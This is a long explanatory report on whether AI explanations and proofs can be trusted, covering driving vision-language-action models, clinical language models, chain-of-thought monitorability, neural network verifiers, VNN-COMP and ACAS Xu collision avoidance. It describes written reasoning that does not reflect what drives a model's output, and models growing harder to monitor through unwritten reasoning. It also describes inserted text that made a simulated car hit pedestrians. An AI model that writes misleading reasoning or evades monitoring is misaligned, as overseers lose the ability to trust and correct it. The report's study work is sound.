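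Unlike a physician looking at one map, DeGrave and colleagues knew how the training data had been assembled, had test results from other hospitals, and could compare and edit many images. They used explanations to identify the shortcut after other evidence had shown that there probably was one.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training images and checked that the resulting models relied on them. They evaluated three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, scores for how strongly a model responds to a concept such as "stripes", and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None was effective at revealing an unknown artefact. The results were especially poor for artefacts that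 are hard to notice, such as a blurred background.

They also found false alarms, in which attribution maps suggested that a model depended on an artefact when it did not. A developer who trusted such a map might spend months removing hospital markers from a dataset without fixing the real fault. Because the maps can also miss real shortcuts, a clean-looking set is weak evidence that a classifier has none. A suspicious set is a reason to run an editing test, but does not by itself show that the classifier uses a shortcut.

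*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more encouraging results. It tests explanation methods by comparing explanations of models that rely on an artefact with explanations of models that do not. Some methods reportedly do carry information about unknown shortcuts, though often in a form people cannot see, so a computer might detect a difference that a radiologist would miss. However, the developer would need a comparison model known to be free of the shortcut, and would probably use that model instead.

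### Driving models that write their reasons

Some recent driving systems, called vision-language-action models, write a short account of the scene before choosing a path. NVIDIA says this written reasoning improves both driving and explainability in Alpamayo, its open family of such models. An Alpamayo model receives camera images and a record of the car's recent motion. It might write that it will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes how a separate component then draws the path from the language model's stored internal state, which includes the written sentence. That component also has information from the cameras, so the sentence can influence the path but doesn't have to.

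An early experiment suggested that it had almost no influence. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a training set of about 50,000 driving situations from real recordings, each with written reasoning that led up to the human driver's path. They trained versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model with different inputs removed and scored the paths out of 100 over three seconds. The "recorded" test compares the planned path with a human driver's. In the "simulated" test, the car follows its own plan while other road users replay their recorded movements.

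| What the model used | Recorded test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, written reasoning, and text giving the car's motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Only the text giving motion and route | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Cameras and written reasoning, without the text | 54.6 | 79.2 |

A model without cameras scored as well as one with them, because over three seconds a car mostly continues what it was already doing. This is a serious weakness in the scoring, since if camera input doesn't affect the score, reasoning about that input can hardly affect it, even in a model able to use such reasoning.

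Other parts of the experiment are more convincing. When the team replaced the written driving decision with an incompatible one from another situation, the simulated score was still 92.2, though a path that followed the new decision should have scored much worse. When they reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded motion but left the camera images alone, the planned path also reversed. The written reasoning still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected, so it would have misled a passenger about which way the car planned to turn.

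#### Simulated roads

In *VLADriveBench*, a 2026 paper from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on models that other groups had released. They replaced a model's reasoning with other text during simulated drives, keeping everything else the same. As a control, they removed the model's own text and reinserted it using the same procedure. This changed nothing in any of 24 experiments, so the procedure itself did not disturb the path.

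One of the models, ORION, looked trustworthy when the team only compared its words with its driving. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed was consistent with its action in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Its reasoning was otherwise poor, and in pedestrian scenes 60–72% of its accounts mentioned something that was not there. The team then took some of ORION's reasoning from a moment when it had braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the planned path at 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it at 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres. The inserted text therefore affected the path, but not through its meaning. ORION's words and actions agreed because both responded to the same scene.

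In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the planned path on an empty road, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it. The effects added up over a drive. When the model's reasoning repeatedly included another car ahead, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have, a difference of about a third of the route.

The same connection could also cause a crash. The team put obstacles on the simulated road for which the model always stopped without intervention, and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the model still braked as usual. Nguyen and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator whose images differ from the real recordings on which NVIDIA trained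 Alpamayo. They expect the unfamiliar images to have weakened the model's use of its cameras, so they treat the size of the effects as an upper limit. Four trials per condition also give only a rough idea of how often such a crash would happen.

#### Recorded roads

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used real recordings instead. They tested ORION, another model called AutoVLA, and two Alpamayo models, R1 and 1.5. Any change of wording might disturb a path slightly, so for each edit they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

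Δ = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

Here a_own is the path the model draws from its own reasoning, a_edit and a_paraphrase are the paths after the edit and the paraphrase, and D is the average distance between two paths. For scale, the paper compares the result with how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked.

For ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path by an average of 15.7% of the camera effect, while edits that changed the driving decision moved it by only 3.3%. These models reacted mainly to whether normal-looking text was in the usual place. For Alpamayo 1.5, edits that changed the decision moved the path by 14–19% of the camera effect. The largest shift came when another language model rewrote the decision, which moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres and its end point by 2.1 metres. The results agree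 with Uber's about which models respond to meaning, and suggest that on familiar images the cameras affect the path far more than the text does.

In a simpler test, Manalu and colleagues left the reasoning unaltered and checked whether a stated move to the left or right ended on that side. AutoVLA's moves did so in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance, and its typical end point was almost the same whether the stated direction was left or right. The measure may explain part of this result, because Alpamayo's stated moves are often small adjustments within a lane, and a small move to the left on a road that bends right can still finish to the right of where it began. Even so, the stated direction would not have helped a passenger predict where the car would go.

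How much the text affects the path is thus a different question from how well it describes the path, and the models rank in nearly opposite orders on the two.

| Model | Does changing the meaning of the text move the path? | Does the path match the model's own text? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | No clear effect in either study | Speed: 74–100% of cases (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| AutoVLA | Slightly (Manalu and colleagues) | Direction: 187 of 202, and 66 of 74 |
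| Alpamayo R1 | Yes, but less than for 1.5 in both studies | Direction: 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes in both studies | Direction: 71 of 155 |

An observer who checked only whether the written reasoning matched the driving would pick AutoVLA or ORION as the model with the more faithful reasoning. This matters for safety monitors such as the one studied in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which compares the written reasoning with the planned path while the car is driving. A mismatch justifies an alert whatever its cause, but a match does not show that the reasoning produced the path.

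#### Conflicting evidence on Alpamayo

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that contradictory reasoning did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path, even when they hid various parts of its input. They tested this on a single scene, chosen as representative. The result shows, as Uber's trials with the stopped car do, that the reasoning text can have no effect on the path. But one scene is poor evidence of how often this happens, so the averages from hundreds of recorded scenes deserve more weight.

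Their study consists mainly of 7,285 questions about what affects the car in a scene, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Across 13 models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the accuracy of the planned paths. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, while the general-purpose model it is based on answered 71%. Random guessing would get about 46%. The team marked answers as wrong if it could not parse them, so some of Alpamayo's low score may come from its having become worse at giving yes-or-no answers rather than from a failure to understand the scene.

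How a company trains such a model probably affects the link between its words and actions. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, and attribute the difference to the later model's reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good outputs. But they also report that version 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues, by contrast, describe reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models.

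Rewarding a driving model for good paths doesn't necessarily improve its reasoning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person compare the reasoning of Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. The researchers then trained a second model to spot contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the path, and used its scores as a reward. The resulting driving model's reasoning was 4% more consistent than with an existing method that rewards agreement between words and actions, and 18% more consistent than with training on path error alone. It also responded 1.6 times as strongly to the changes in artificially altered scenes. But the researchers also show that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for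 faithfulness, because a model can write reasoning that is consistent with its path without having used that reasoning to compute it.

A stronger link between the text and the car's path isn't always desirable, either. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's written accounts matched the scene. If the path follows the text, a false statement that the road is clear leads to a bad plan. If it doesn't, the car is safer from such errors, but the text no longer explains what the car does. The paper proposes adjusting how strongly the text steers the path, and reports that this improves driving. But the same sentence might then control the path in one situation and hardly affect it in another, so the car would have to record the setting alongside the text for an investigator to interpret it.

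NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters. The experiments above used earlier, smaller models. R1 and 1.5 already differ so much that the experiments' results should not be applied to the new model without repeating the tests.

### Language models that explain a diagnosis

There is less evidence on clinical language models. The most direct test removes written reasoning steps one at a time. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), language models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one step, reran the model and counted the step as causal if the answer changed. They also compared how often a removal turned a right answer wrong with how often it turned a wrong answer right, because removing a step the model needs should cause more errors than it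 fixes.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises such a test by Afolabi and colleagues. Removing a single step from the model's explanation changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and those changes improved the answer about as often as they harmed it. According to the review, this pattern is consistent with reasoning made up to support an answer that the model had already reached.

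The 10% figure has other possible explanations. A diagnosis usually rests on several findings that point the same way, so the test has the same weakness as deleting redundant features one at a time. The model can also work out a missing step from the question. The figure is therefore better evidence that single steps are dispensable than that the reasoning as a whole has no effect on the answer. The balance between harm and benefit is harder to explain in these ways. It suggests that many of the changed answers came from disturbing the prompt rather than from losing a valid reason, although 100 questions are too few to be sure of a small difference.

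The test also used multiple-choice exam questions, whereas a physician's real questions are more open and new results arrive over several days. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* says the main thing still missing is a test on free-text answers over time. It also explains why the usual way of grading clinical reasoning can't replace such a test. Graders check the written steps against a list of what a good answer should contain, and a model can satisfy the whole list with steps that had no part in its answer.

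*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) argues that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading indicators of faithfulness in clinical decision support. A model that relies on a shortcut may well give the same answer every time, and several models trained on similar text may share the shortcut. A hospital that gets matching explanations from three models learns something about how common the explanation is in medical writing, but little about why any of the models chose the diagnosis.

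### Reasoning that is never written down

Removing a step can change the answer only if the model needs to write that step down. In the OpenAI paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how this need changes as developers improve their models. They studied general models, not clinical ones. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm, in this case from its written reasoning.

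Wang and colleagues measured how well models solve problems without writing any steps, and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Both abilities should make written reasoning less informative. The team found that models improved at unwritten reasoning as their basic training made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's design also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the written steps. The team calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor in this way. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

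If the same holds for medical questions, step-removal tests will find fewer and fewer causal steps in newer models. The written reasons could still be accurate. An experienced doctor may recognise shingles at a glance and then correctly list the one-sided rash and burning pain that led to the diagnosis. Removing a line from that list would not change the diagnosis. When a model no longer needs its written steps, the test cannot show whether they are accurate or invented.

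Changing the patient's record can still show what a model's diagnosis depends on, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. In the shingles case, a researcher could put the rash on both sides and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is slower, because someone who knows medicine has to check that each altered record still describes a possible patient and decide what a sound model should answer.

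## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so a program can analyze all the inputs in a set at once instead of trying them one by one. Such a program, called a verifier, needs the network's weights and an exact statement of the property to prove.

### Networks and specifications

Verifiers work best on ReLU networks, which pass an input x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a grid of weights W, adds constants b, and replaces any negative result with zero:

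h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The last layer usually has no ReLU. Each entry of h is the output of one neuron, which is active if that output is positive and inactive if it is zero. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network of three such neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

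max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

When the weights are 1 and −1, a reader can work out what the network does. Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and −1.03, and the reader can no longer easily tell what the network computes.

A specification consists of a set P of allowed inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. The network f meets it if f(x) is in S for every x in P. A single counterexample, an x in P with f(x) outside S, disproves the property.

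Nobody can write a specification for "labels every dog as a dog". As Bollig points out, this would take an exact definition of a picture of a dog, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Verifiers prove narrower properties, most often local robustness. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), which uses verifiers to build explanations (the subject of a later section), defines it for a classifier that scores each label and picks the highest. For an input x and a limit ε, the classifier is locally robust if

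argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

where argmax gives the label with the highest score. If x is an X-ray and ε is 2% of the brightness range, no combination of changes of up to 2% to individual pixels can alter the label. That covers many patterns that no scanner would produce. It leaves out a sideways shift of the image by one pixel, which can change the pixels along every edge by far more than 2%. The property also doesn't require the label to be right, so a classifier can be robust around a scan and still miss the tumour in it.

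A proof of local robustness covers one scan and its close variants, so the next patient's scan needs another proof. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also defines global robustness, which applies to all inputs at once. To check it, a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

Bollig's notes also include a fairness property, which requires a lending model to give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. The same formula can express the corner check for the hypothetical pneumonia classifier, where any two images in a set R must get the same label if they match everywhere outside the corner. R is difficult to choose because "all realistic chest X-rays" has no exact definition, so a developer would probably have to settle for small neighbourhoods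 around particular scans.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier returns one of three results: "proved", "violated" (with a counterexample) or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated". Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete.

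A verifier for ReLU networks can have both. Bollig rewrites each neuron, with input z and output h, as two cases: either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z. The question then becomes a formula made of linear inequalities, and an algorithm can decide any such formula. The time this takes limits verifiers in practice.

### Bound propagation

The cheapest way to prove a property is to track the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A weighted sum of the inputs is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit:

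largest value = b + Σ (wᵢuᵢ where wᵢ > 0) + Σ (wᵢlᵢ where wᵢ < 0)

Swapping the limits gives the smallest value. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the output. The method is sound because each range contains every value the neuron can reach, but it may also contain unreachable values.

A network with two neurons shows how this happens. Both inputs lie in [0, 1], and the property to prove is y ≤ 1:

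h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property is true, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1], and by the same reasoning so does h₂. Adding the two ranges gives only y ≤ 2. For y to equal 2, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 1, which is impossible because h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ = 1 requires x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same inputs, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

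### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and compute new bounds for each. In the example, it can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂, at most 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | x₂ − x₁, at most 1 | 1 |

In the first case, x₂ − x₁ is zero or negative, so the second neuron is inactive and y = x₁ − x₂. This is at most 1 because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 0. In the second case, the first neuron is inactive and y = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1 by the same argument. Every input falls into at least one of the cases, so y ≤ 1 for every input.

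If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the bound of 1 would not have settled either case. Verifiers therefore also search for counterexamples while they try to prove a property. Here, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1, which refutes the property.

A full branch-and-bound run repeats these steps on a list of open cases. The verifier takes a case off the list and computes its bounds. For local robustness, it needs a lower bound on how far the original label's score stays above every other label's score. If that bound is positive, the case is closed. Otherwise, the verifier splits the case in two and puts both halves on the list. The property is proved when the list is empty.

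A verifier can also split the input ranges. Cutting the range of x₁ in half improves the bound on y only from 2 to 1.5. Cutting the range of x₂ as well gives four squares, and plain intervals give y ≤ 1 in each. But that makes four cases instead of two, and an image has thousands of inputs to cut. De Palma and colleagues split on neurons for this reason.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Many leading verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. This gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x₁ and x₂ and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. The bounds are looser in a larger network, because each neuron that could be either active or inactive adds some error, which later layers can amplify.

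### Why the exact problem is hard

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n neurons may need 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to avoid this kind of growth on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A method that could always decide this quickly would also give a fast method for a large family of other hard problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

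Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a set of switches, each on (1) or off (0), and a list of n clauses. Each clause names three switch positions, at least one of which must hold. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where a term is x if the switch should be on and 1 − x if it should be off. The result is 1 if at least one term holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so its output reaches n exactly when some setting of the switches solves the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output ever reaches n could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

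A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, but the proof needs each one to act as a switch that is either off (0) or on (1). Katz and colleagues added neurons to rule out the values in between, but as written these give 0 for x = 0.5, which their condition accepts. One fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, since this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the original proof and shows that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), adds that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness.

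NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real questions are easier. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input during the search. It then repairs the mismatch, and splits on a neuron only after several repairs. They tested it on 45 networks of 300 neurons each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others. One property still took about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing to prove for 41 of the networks, and the other four runs timed out. Computing time also rose steeply with the size of the input region. For one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

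A timeout leaves the property undecided. The network may be safe but the proof too long to finish, or there may be a counterexample that the search did not reach. De Palma and colleagues point out that verifiers that are complete in theory are incomplete in practice because users have to set time limits. In a safety case, a timeout has to count as "not proved", however many other cases the verifier settled before it stopped.

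### What current verifiers can solve

The best comparison of current tools comes from a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

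Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. If a guess is right with probability p, it gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 93.75%. The penalty discourages careless answers, but a tool whose guesses were wrong one time in twenty would still gain points on average, and no certifier would accept that error rate in a proof.

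The main track had 3,373 problems. The table shows the four tools that solved the most, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline.

| Tool | Solved | Proved | Violated | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
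| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes similar bounds but never splits. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which gives a rough idea of how much the proofs depend on splitting. Vibecheck came second although its two developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months.

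Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. On the collision-avoidance networks from 2017, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, though on faster hardware. The type of network now often matters more than its size. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. It solved 61.5% of 200 problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Current driving models are also much larger than the photograph classifier. Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, has about 250 times as many parameters.

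Timeouts remain common on image classifiers, including those trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. About 5% of the questions timed out overall, and 14.33% did for one classifier. That classifier labelled 85.37% of its test images correctly, and the verifier proved it both correct and robust on 60.28% of all the test images. Because of the timeouts, the true share could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The competition used 60 of these questions, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

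The percentages don't predict how well a verifier would do on a hospital's own network. The people who proposed the problems often removed the easy ones, which lowers the scores, while many teams tune their tools to each set of problems, which raises the scores.

#### When nobody knows the right answer

The organisers usually don't know in advance whether a property is true. If two tools disagree, the tool that answered "violated" has to supply a working counterexample. If no tool finds one, a "proved" answer counts as correct without anyone checking it.

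On the vision transformer problems, for example, a tool called ACT answered "proved" on all 200, while the overall winner did so on 123. But whoever assembled the set had tried to remove every problem with a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably also have got full marks. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may be unsound on them, and we can't tell which from the score.

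Two other sets are more informative. One turns 3-SAT puzzles into networks, much as in the hardness proof, using 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. Four tools got all 100 right. The other set hides counterexamples where standard searches tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN got 59 of the 60 problems in that set right, and its one error there was its only wrong answer in the main track.

The organisers' count of wrong answers combines false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or didn't work. False proofs are more dangerous because they could put an unsafe network into service, whereas an invalid counterexample wastes a developer's time. A tool called Agate had 955 wrong answers, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

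### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network, and either output may differ from the result of the formula in the proof.

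This caused trouble in the competition. In earlier years, a counterexample counted even if it exceeded the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property could therefore be true within the exact limits but false within the looser ones. One tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers could in principle have to accept both answers.

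In 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. They then ran the network on that input, using a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly broke the property, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had answered "proved" lost points. If the output broke the property only when they allowed an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full marks, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had answered "proved". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The organisers' run also rounds its results, so the verdict on a very close case may depend on the software and the machine.

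A proof over the real numbers does not account for rounding, so it applies to a slightly different network from the one running in a medical device or an aircraft. The proof is safest when it leaves a margin for this difference. If the output must stay below 1, the developer can prove that it stays below 0.999 and show separately that rounding on the actual chip never adds more than 0.001.

Verifiers round their own calculations too. Katz and colleagues used limited-precision arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the original equations if it exceeded a millionth. They say this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. Some later tools handle rounding better. PyRAT, according to its developers, accounts for it when running on an ordinary processor.

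### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program, and its code can contain errors even if the method behind it is sound. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) cite several such errors in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Anyone can easily check an answer of "violated" by running the network on the counterexample, but an answer of "proved" comes with no input that would confirm it.

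Some verifiers therefore write out their proof for a separate program to check. For the two-neuron network, the proof could be a tree with one split and two branches. In the branch where x₁ ≥ x₂, it would record that y = x₁ − x₂, and that adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1. The checker confirms that the two branches cover every input and that the arithmetic in each is right. It doesn't have to choose the split or find the inequalities itself, so it can be much shorter and simpler than the verifier, and it can use exact fractions without becoming too slow. An error in the verifier would then produce a proof that the checker rejects.

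The main obstacle is the memory and time that such proofs require. Marabou, a verifier that can produce them, adds to the tree with every split, so the proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues say that storing it takes a lot of memory, and that the verifier runs more slowly because it has to switch off any shortcuts that its proof format cannot express.

Elboher and colleagues propose shrinking the network before verifying it. Their method merges neurons with similar ranges and replaces them with an interval wide enough to cover everything the originals could contribute. The verifier then needs two shorter proofs, one that the property holds for the smaller network and one that the smaller network's range of outputs always includes the original's output. Merging can make that range too wide to prove the property. In the two-neuron example, h₁ and h₂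 seem ideal to merge because their ranges are identical, but merging them gives y an interval of [0, 2], which is too wide to prove y ≤ 1. The method would have to undo the merge and try again. Elboher and colleagues describe this work as preliminary and have not yet measured how much it saves.

VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. For now, users of most leading tools have to trust the verifier's code or run a second, independently written verifier on the same property. A checked proof would remove the need to trust that code, but it would apply only to the exact weights in the file. A developer who retrains the network would have to prove the property again.

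## What has been proved about learned systems in aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Aviation has the strongest proofs, because some of its networks are small and take only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. Cars and medical scanners mostly depend on images, which make it difficult even to state the property to prove.

### Collision avoidance

Rules worldwide require large commercial aircraft to carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is ACAS X. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, gives one of five advisories: turn left weakly, turn left strongly, turn right weakly, turn right strongly, or "clear of conflict". An optimisation program worked out a score for each advisory in every situation on a large grid. The aircraft looks up its situation and follows the advisory with the best score.

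The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. A reduced version with 120 million situations still needs over 2 GB. Older avionics have only about 120 MB available, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The team therefore trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores. The two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so small errors can change the advice. With ordinary training, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%.

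In simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most measures, perhaps because it smooths out the jumps between grid points. But it can give advice that the table would not. Developers later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Katz and colleagues analysed these smaller networks with Reluplex.

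The researchers proved that none of the 42 networks they tested ever reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. They also checked a single network in cases where the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should then either continue that turn or report "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither and its output differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the same fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

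A third property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the team later accepted the behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score after advising a turn. That may be a good reason to accept the result, but a certifier would want to see the reason before the check, since developers could excuse almost any failure afterwards.

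### From one network to a whole encounter

Each of these proofs covers a single run of a network, but in flight the system chooses a new advisory every second while the aircraft is still responding to the last one. A turn in the wrong direction would also satisfy the first property. Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the network together with the aircraft's motion.

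In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) to find which earlier situations could lead to one. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, to keep the number of situations finite. The method runs the network without analysing its layers, so it works for any network design.

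The search usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the cases without rounding, and the original networks also failed. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within its range of about 18.5 km, but the drone was too slow to get clear.

They did prove the system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, around the speed of sound. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so the aircraft would have to round them in the same way. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, a collision occurred with the original networks.

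Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, and the drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of the collisions. There were on average 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million such encounters, and 1.5 million is the number of encounters that developers had used to evaluate the original networks.

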